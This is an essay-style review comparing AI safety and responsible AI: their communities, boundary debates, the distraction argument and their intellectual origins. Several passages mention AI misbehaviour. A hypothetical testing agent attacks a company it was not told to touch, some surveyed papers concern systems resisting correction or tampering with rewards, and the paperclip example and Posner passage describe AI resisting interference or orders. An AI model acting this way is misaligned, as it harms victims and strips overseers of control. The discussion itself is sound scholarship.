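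They illustrate the role of career advice and forums with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the forums. Organisers inside the community have also worried about this route. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Career advice can also teach newcomers which jobs earn respect. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours features researchers more than founders.

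Forecasting affects how people work as well as what they believe. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. The habit has spread to politicians. Hendrix said that Senator Chuck Schumer had gone round the room at a forum on AI asking participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. Forecasting can also expose disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent.

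Research brings in people who may not share the community's ideas. Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and regarded it as just another grant. Fashion and company also draw people in. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, as quoted by Transformer, attributed the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts compute, partly to the demand for advisers and grant recipients and partly to the "free pizza".

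Prize competitions can spread beliefs about AI risk or test them, depending on what they reward. In 2022 an "AI Safety Arguments Competition" offered $20,000, which encouraged entrants to learn to argue for a view they might not yet hold. The Future Fund's competition that year instead offered money to anyone who could change the fund's estimates of AI risk.

Ahmed also accused the community of hiding its connections. She said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention that a project was related to effective altruism, but she didn't say how often. She had also met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. This fits her picture of a close social group, but it also suggests that people can belong to the group without sharing all its beliefs.

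Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later summarised the study as describing a culture focused mainly on the technical problem of aligning AI. AI safety researchers themselves report more variety. Many of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected, and concluded that the field was more split than outsiders might infer. This disagreement makes it less likely that the community simply hands down a fixed set of conclusions, but it doesn't refute the claim that the researchers form one community, because people can share forums, funders and methods and still disagree.

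The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had looked for papers that were having trouble finding a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often objected that such papers were too negative about a community. The contributors reviewed one another's work. This may have kept defensive reviewers from blocking good research, but it also means that other critics of AI safety reviewed the study's critique of the field.

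### Distance from universities

Some of the separation between the two fields began in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Safety researchers had their own reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. Alex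 Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

Transformer argues that these habits save time but let a small group mistake agreement for truth. The essay also reports a complaint from language processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the usual conferences.

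Several readers who replied on Transformer objected. One thought most of the criticism was "a few years out of date", because organisations that had once recruited among effective altruists now looked elsewhere, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. Another wrote that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, publish at a main conference. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the essay that the community puts speed ahead of checking its assumptions. The essay's own figures partly support the objectors, since applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. A larger pool of applicants probably includes more outsiders, though it doesn't show whom the programme accepts or what they believe afterwards.

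The essay discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This makes its criticism hard to dismiss as an outsider's hostility, but most of its interviewees work in or close to AI safety.

### Reasons that papers don't show

Bo and colleagues interviewed people from both fields, most of whom thought that the two communities had similar goals. One said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and described how hard it was to find experts in human-centred AI to work with. Some of the disengagement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found may therefore come from researchers not knowing whom to ask. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, which people who refuse to deal with the other field would be unlikely to attend.

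The interviews also describe research that never took place. One person had planned an experiment on how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, and dropped it after losing a grant. By comparison, another interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. A theorist avoided studies with human subjects because she feared colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research". A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, said that staff from the policy, communications and legal teams searched drafts closely for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. A count of publications therefore can't show whether a topic is neglected because of a lack of interest or because people who want to study it can't.

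Memorable stories may not be typical. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated the obstacles to research with human subjects from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while harm to one's career averaged only 0.9. Bo and her co-authors, who all have experience of research with human subjects, concluded that the field undervalues it. They acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic.

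Researchers' own labels also differ from those used in quantitative studies. Of the 93 people surveyed, 77 identified with more than one area of research, such as technical work and governance, while Roytburg and Miller had to place authors in either safety or ethics to calculate homophily. But members see only their own part of a field, so nobody could have learned from a few conversations that safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety.

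Almost none of this testimony goes back as far as 2016. The people Bo and colleagues surveyed had worked in the area for 4.4 years on average, and only one of the 17 interviewees reported ten years or more. Laufer and colleagues contacted people who had taken part in FAccT since 2018, and Ahmed's study began in 2022. Those who remember the early years now recall them knowing about the later quarrels between the fields. O'Neil wrote her report in December 2014, before those quarrels, and she mentioned neither AI safety nor superintelligence. She had missed two talks, and a workshop on fairness had little reason to discuss either subject, but nothing she wrote suggests that the people in Montreal were defining themselves against another field.

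## Arguments over where one field ends and the other begins

Researchers have tried to separate AI safety from responsible AI by when the harm happens, what the research is for, and which methods it uses. Each of these boundaries puts some researchers in a field they wouldn't call their own. People keep arguing about them because where the boundary falls affects whom governments consult and what funders will pay for.

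### Near-term and long-term harm

By 2016 people were already dividing the subject into near-term and long-term issues. The first AI Now symposium had "Near-Term" in its title, and that October Baum (2016) wrote that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, one of the symposium's chairs, who called such talk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

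Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentist" and "futurist". He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Under that division, someone who audits hospital models and someone who worries about extinction are on the same side.

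In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the split a mistake. They argued that people concerned with the distant future should care about present problems, because the policies and collaborations that form around those problems could affect how things turn out later. For example, a government that trains inspectors to check hospital models will already have inspectors when more capable systems arrive. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also thought that people working on present problems could use the forecasting done by those concerned with the distant future.

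This shows that the two sets of problems are connected, but two fields can be connected and still have a clear border. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and argued that the border itself is confused, because "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study existing AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
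- **Certainty:** whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. Applying them to some examples shows where the simple contrast fails.

| Question | AI system | Effects | Certainty | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool reject qualified women more often than men? | Existing | Immediate | High | Moderate |
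| Could biased hiring and lending tools make inequality permanent? | Existing | Long-term | Low | Very large |
| Why did an AI agent break into a company's servers during a test? | Existing | Immediate | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Could a system far more capable than people escape control? | Much more advanced | Long-term | Low | Extreme |

The hiring tool is near-term in every column and the escape of a superhuman system is long-term in every column, but permanent inequality fits neither description. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting questions like this, about the lasting effects of current systems, because neither camp regarded them as its own.

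A break-in by an AI agent poses a different problem for a boundary based on time, which assigns present harms to responsible AI and future ones to AI safety. Suppose a laboratory is testing how well an agent finds security flaws, and the agent attacks a real company that nobody told it to touch. AI safety researchers have long studied unauthorised action as a danger of future systems, but this attack would be a present problem with a victim and a record of events. The boundary would then move the subject into responsible AI, although the same people would still be working on it with the same methods.

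The labels also lead people to misread one another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who argued in 2016 that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat never assumed that superintelligence was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had objected that nobody could work on the problem productively, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

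The disagreement over whether to focus on present or future harms often comes from a disagreement about evidence. Some researchers want to work on the most extreme dangers, even if that requires speculation, while others want to work on problems they can already observe. Moral views matter too, since someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably study social justice whatever they expect from future AI.

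*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the Trust & Technology Initiative in Cambridge, recommends more work on the period in between, the next 5 to 15 years. It describes near-term work as reactive, since concern about algorithmic bias grew only after well-publicised failures such as the parole scores. It describes long-term work as too abstract to guide present decisions. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they can, it is often too late to change them. Studying a middle period might avoid both problems, but it adds a third category to the timeline and leaves open which field should study it.

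### Any research that reduces harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding of Stanford University and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, applies regardless of when the harm occurs. It covers biased decisions as well as terrorist attacks, and research by lawyers as well as programmers.

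They expect many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that those researchers often follow a narrower one in practice. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. An influential paper from 2021, for instance, defined safety research in machine learning "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Under the "Engineering Conception", research counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each is.

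Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the definitions by whether they explain why the field's typical projects belong together and whether they help to reduce harm.

The Catastrophic Conception does a poor job of explaining technical safety research, most of which consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. Under this conception, if two researchers ran the same experiment, only the one who added a paragraph about future systems would be doing AI safety, which favours people already concerned about such systems. The Engineering Conception leaves out arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them, though few people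 would deny that both belong to AI safety.

Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing. They imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. In the community that follows the Safety Conception, people choose projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent. That community naturally does best, but adopting a definition doesn't ensure that people choose projects well. People could also define AI safety as the study of catastrophes and still divide money between AI safety and AI ethics on merit.

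Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their definition would take resources away from work on catastrophic risks. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but they suspect it does not have more merit than other work. A researcher who thinks extinction is the greatest danger could therefore accept the definition as fair in principle and still expect to lose funding under it.

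Hiring tools show how much of responsible AI the definition would include. Imagine three projects on a model that selects job applicants for interview:

- A statistician measures how often the model rejects qualified women and tries to reduce the difference. She aims to prevent harm, so her project is AI safety.
- A lawyer designs a procedure that gives rejected applicants an explanation and a way to appeal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work of this kind mainly seeks understanding or justice for people a system has already affected, so it is AI safety only to the extent that it also prevents harm.
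- A philosopher asks whether employers should have so much power over applicants in the first place. They count questions of power and legitimacy as largely separate from harm reduction, so her project falls outside.

The Safety Conception thus counts fairness research that measures and corrects as AI safety, but excludes much of the rest of responsible AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, so scholars who dispute either assumption would often be outside the field. Because Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields at once, the statistician can work in both responsible AI and AI safety.

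She might gain from joining. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety funders to consider research that doesn't mention catastrophe, conferences to accept work on both kinds of harm, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Silva argues that the label is also valuable because the narrow definition of safety determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety frameworks. But calling bias a safety problem would not by itself add it to those frameworks, because someone would still have to decide how biased a model must be before the company delays its release.

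A wider definition of AI safety could gain the field supporters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey that described AI safety to machine learning researchers as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Of the respondents, 68 per cent wanted the field to have higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey from 2016. The paper acknowledges that the increase may be due to the surveys' different definitions of AI safety.

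Companies might also gain from either definition, as long as the single word "safety" covers many separate tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that under the Catastrophic Conception a developer can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Under their own definition, a developer could cite a fairness audit as proof of its commitment to safety while doing nothing about dangerous capabilities.

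Policymakers have used "safety" to cover different kinds of harm. Writing for Tech Policy Press in 2024, Victor Zhenyi Wang compared the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill. The Blueprint treats discrimination as a safety issue, while the bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and major financial damage, so a discriminatory hiring tool could be unsafe under the Blueprint but of no concern under the bill. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. He also quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

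### Technical guarantees and social systems

Researchers in both fields can study the same hiring tool but use different methods. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety researchers look for technical guarantees and treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values and interests a system's objective represents.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, set out to show that technical safety research is much broader than the study of extinction. They worried that equating the two excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt the extinction argument oppose safety measures in general. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed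 references from 11 influential papers. After removing duplicates, they had 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", for example a classifier that makes mistakes because someone mislabelled part of its training data. The next largest covered a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model works. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technologies such as aircraft and medicines safe.

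The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for it will find many papers about bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required each paper to state a need for safe AI, which should have removed some irrelevant ones. They also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review shows that much ordinary engineering can reasonably count as AI safety, but not that the engineers consider themselves part of the same field as MIRI.

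The review also widens AI safety in a different direction from Harding and Kirk-Giannini. Its search terms don't include "fair" or "bias". The search would easily find a test of whether the hospital's model copes with typing errors in patient records, but it would probably miss interviews with patients the hospital turned away.

Safety engineers often reject the idea that a model can be safe in isolation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of how well a model tells two categories apart, argues that safety is a property of a whole system of machines, people and institutions. It describes claims that a component is safe or unbiased as "merely technical artifice" without a context of use. A safety claim must also cover every situation the analysts have foreseen, whereas an accuracy score can be high even if the model fails badly in a few of them.

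For the hospital, this would mean studying the ward as well as the model, to find out whether doctors notice a strange ranking and have time to question it, and whether a patient can get a mistake corrected before it harms her. These are also questions for responsible AI, so in this case good safety engineering and sociotechnical research would look much the same. The approach is harder to apply to systems that don't exist yet and have no context of use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an AI agent that pursues goals by itself.

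One field can take up the other's subjects without adopting its methods. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints, with "safety" covering bias and ethics. Researchers in this work typically turn the social problem into a collection of harmful prompts, a list of requests the model should refuse, and a scoring scheme. They often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit the people who will use the system. A chatbot could score well by refusing to say that men make better engineers, and still rank men higher when an employer asks it to assess job applications.

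AI safety has changed in response to some of this criticism. According to Bo and colleagues, its focus on technology led researchers to sideline AI's complex effects on society, and the field has since expanded to include system safety and technical work on governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison of the two fields because it tries to bring social science into AI safety. They also suggest that some tension between the fields may come more from the disciplines people trained in than from disagreement about values.

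### Does concern about extinction distract from present harm?

Crawford's complaint of 2016 became much more common in 2023, after well-known AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Roytburg and Miller call it the Distraction Argument. It can be set out as follows:

1. Money, expertise and public attention are limited.
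2. Concern about extinction takes some of them away from the harm that AI systems already do.
3. The present harm is real and falls disproportionately on marginalised people, while extinction is speculative.
4. People should therefore pay less attention to extinction.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) disputes the third step, responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. He says that anyone who dismisses the danger would need to be at least that sure of being right, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so sure.

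The aviation figure is a risk per flight, so it isn't strictly comparable with the risk from a technology over a century, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even the sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 38,000 times Price's limit.

One objection to Price's principle is that it would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but this answers the objection only if those claims deserve some trust. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that how we should prioritize immediate and distant harm depends partly on whether the leading arguments for existential risk are sound. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate those arguments, but it doesn't determine how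 much to spend on them compared with biased hiring tools.

The second step is a factual claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw no headlines, while others saw five about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, depending on their group. Participants then rated various outcomes.

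The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harm, which people considered more likely than catastrophe. One result from the second experiment did support the distraction argument, as people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

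Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments measured public opinion, whereas critics worry at least as much about money and regulation. It says the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Evidence about institutions is more limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites steady or rising Google searches for AI ethics and continued grants to AI ethics organisations. It acknowledges that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but argues that this was to be expected at an international meeting about global problems. A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could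 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In Silva's count of conference papers, ethics research also kept growing as a share of the total while safety research caught up with it.

All this makes it unlikely that concern about extinction has pushed present harm off the agenda. It may still have had a smaller effect, because ethics research might have grown faster without the competition. Measuring that effect would require knowing what funders and researchers would otherwise have done. A donor such as Open Philanthropy might have funded global health instead of AI safety, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. The two fields are more likely to compete directly for a government's fixed budget for studying AI, or for a student choosing a thesis.

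### Can engineers act on structural criticism?

The complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument, is that AI ethics researchers ask for things engineers don't know how to build:

1. Engineers can act on a recommendation only if it tells them what to change in a model, its data or its training.
2. Structural criticism calls for justice or inclusion without specifying such changes.
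3. It therefore gives engineers too little to act on.

This description fits some papers but not fairness research as a whole. A developer who reads only that the hospital's model reproduces social inequality may agree and still not know what to do about it. But fairness research has also produced formulas, error rates and audits that she could use immediately.

Structural criticism need not tell engineers what to change, because they are often the wrong people to ask. A better test is whether it identifies someone who could act and what they should do. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws on the study of disasters to argue that individuals' bad decisions lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows it. In the fatal Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss, managers could have checked whether test drivers were watching the road. That recommendation would not change the car's software,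 but it is specific and the managers could have followed it.

Ideas from AI safety are also hard to turn into practical guidance. The Trust & Technology Initiative says that concerns about human-level AI are so abstract that it is hard to know how they should guide decisions today. Proposals to license large models contain no guidance for engineers on how to change a model, and safety researchers generally address them to governments.

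*Bridging the gap* recommends that the near-term and long-term camps look for policies they can both support for different reasons, an approach based on the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, both might support a law that lets independent inspectors test AI systems, one side to catch discrimination and the other to prepare for more dangerous models. They would still have to decide what the inspectors should test first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that some disagreements between the fields cannot be resolved, and that a healthy field should preserve those that reflect a real difference in values.

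## Arguments over each field's origins

A history of a research field can cover where its ideas came from, who built its institutions, or whether its ideas are right. People who argue over the origins of AI safety and responsible AI often use evidence about one of these questions to settle another. For example, a critic may dismiss an argument because of the people its originator associated with, and a supporter may cite a famous scientist who died decades before the field had a name to give it authority.

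### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the paperclips

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) divides the history of AI safety into three eras. Until about 2000, mathematicians and futurists speculated about advanced AI. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned about it more formally, treating it as a rational agent that picks whatever action has the best expected result. The third era began soon after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when funding grew, experiments became more common and researchers began to question the earlier arguments.

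Bostrom's best-known example, from the second era, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, and it would stop anyone who tried to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly a million paperclips wouldn't solve the problem. The system could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would keep recounting and turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. In 2008, Steve Omohundro made the general point that systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

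There is good evidence that AI safety descends from this work. MIRI's 2014 agenda starts from much the same premise about resources. The institutional links are even easier to trace, since Yudkowsky helped found MIRI's predecessor in 2000 and Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. Burden thinks the publicity for *Superintelligence* may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

But Burden's subject is "AI existential safety", the prevention of disasters at least as bad as human extinction. A history of that subject will naturally focus mostly on people who wrote about extinction, and small accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, hardly belong in it.

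The idea that advanced AI could be dangerous evidently didn't depend on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, even if the organisations did. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of human-level AI at some length in a 2004 book. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post that described his analysis as apparently independent of the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition" but mostly consistent with it. Posner's main addition was the fear that such machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species.

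### Wiener's warning and Good's hope

Some histories start earlier, with Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it. One of his examples was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

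Wiener worried mainly about speed. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns from war games when to push the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

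Tech Policy Press traces concern about existential risk from AI to the early days of cybernetics. In 1960, Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory programmed to maximize production, an example similar to Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips. Wiener concluded that people should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, which is close to what Stuart Russell called the value alignment problem in 2014.

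The similarity between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking doesn't prove that one influenced the other. According to Timelines Wiki, Jonah Sinick pointed out the similarity in 2013, 13 years after Yudkowsky and his colleagues had founded their institute. Muehlhauser (2012) had collected other early statements in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, including Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The community seems more likely to have discovered these predecessors later than to have been building on their work.

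Wiener credited Samuel Butler with warning in 1863 that machines might take control. He also compared his bottle factory to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. Timelines Wiki begins even earlier, with the Golem of Chełm, a story from around 1630 to 1650 about an artificial servant that grew too large to control. An early warning is not enough to start a field, since by that standard AI safety would be nearly 400 years old.

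The mathematician I. J. Good has a stronger claim. In a 1965 essay, he argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden reports that Vernor Vinge drew heavily on this argument in the 1993 essay that popularised the word "singularity" for such a point of runaway progress. Yudkowsky's organisation was first called the Singularity Institute, so the idea can be traced from Good through Vinge to Yudkowsky.

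Gizmodo notes that discussions of AI and the singularity rarely leave out Good's passage about the intelligence explosion. The passage makes him sound more worried than he was. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted people to build one soon, and the early Singularity Institute closely resembled him in this respect. Its official mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it concentrated only later on the dangers of AI that others might build.

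### The pothole and the deleted files

AI safety can also be traced to work that did not involve superintelligence. Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics* from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot may not injure a human being even if ordered to. They wanted a version of this law that a planning program could follow. In one of their examples, a robot repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. In another, a program that has to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

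Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule protects a condition C, such as "this file either exists or has a copy on tape". Suppose a plan takes the world from its initial state W₀ through the states W₁, W₂ and so on to Wₙ. The plan obeys the rule if

whenever C is true in W₀, C is also true in every later state Wⱼ.

A "restore" rule is weaker. It lets the plan break C along the way, for example by unpacking a compressed file, provided that C is true again in Wₙ. If the program cannot carry out the user's order without leaving the file unpacked, the order takes priority. A dont-disturb rule takes priority over orders, so a program that could free disk space only by destroying a protected file would have to refuse.

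The planner checks each action against the rules before adding it to the plan. If deleting a paper would break the rule about files, the planner can first copy the paper to tape or look for something else to delete. It doesn't have to repair damage that was there when it received the order. If some files were already unprotected, it only has to avoid leaving more unprotected. A program that changes nothing therefore obeys all the rules, so they can never contradict one another.

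This is recognisably the side-effects problem that Amodei and colleagues described 22 years later. A dont-disturb rule would save the vase, but somebody would have to write a rule for the vase and everything else in the office. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the program knows the exact state of the world and is the only thing changing it, which is more realistic for a computer's files than for an office with people in it. They ended with open questions, including how the safety of such agents relates to software safety in general, and cited a 1986 survey of software safety by Nancy Leveson.

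Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics" shows that computer scientists could work on AI safety as a technical problem in 1994, six years before the Singularity Institute existed. It also shows that they could do so without fearing superintelligence, since Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that superintelligence was no threat to humanity. The paper is weaker evidence that AI safety was already a field. Weld and Etzioni called it "a call to arms", but Yampolskiy was still asking readers to start journals and conferences for AI safety in 2013.

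AI safety's connection to safety engineering is also looser than its name suggests. According to Tech Policy Press, conventional safety science studies a technology under standard operating conditions, while people concerned with existential risk worry about what happens outside them. Engineers can estimate how often brakes fail from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for a machine more capable than its makers.

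### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a much more hostile history. It concerns the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most mental tasks. Gebru had co-written *Gender Shades*, and Google dismissed her in 2020. Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics in the 21st century. It stands for seven overlapping ideologies:

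- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to extend their abilities and their lives.
- **Extropianism** adds the hope of settling space and creating minds very different from human ones.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism** is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
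- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** are the movements described earlier, one concerned with doing the most good and the other with the distant future.

The core of the argument, as presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, has three steps:

1. Building AGI has become a dominant goal in AI.
2. A shared set of values, which Gebru and Torres find in the seven ideologies, motivates much of this goal.
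3. Those values have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

Few people would dispute that AI companies want to build AGI. Some evidence also supports the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies. Timelines Wiki describes AI safety from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its key early funders. Brennan, who wrote a critical reply called *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, still finds the concept useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats,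 who would look much alike to a medieval peasant.

The existence of these shared assumptions doesn't show how much they contributed to the race to build AGI. A company might pursue AGI because it expects large profits, and an engineer might join because the work is interesting and well paid. Gebru and Torres could accept both motives and still argue that the ideologies made AGI seem a sensible goal. To test that, a historian would need to know what the founders of AI companies read and believed before they raised any money.

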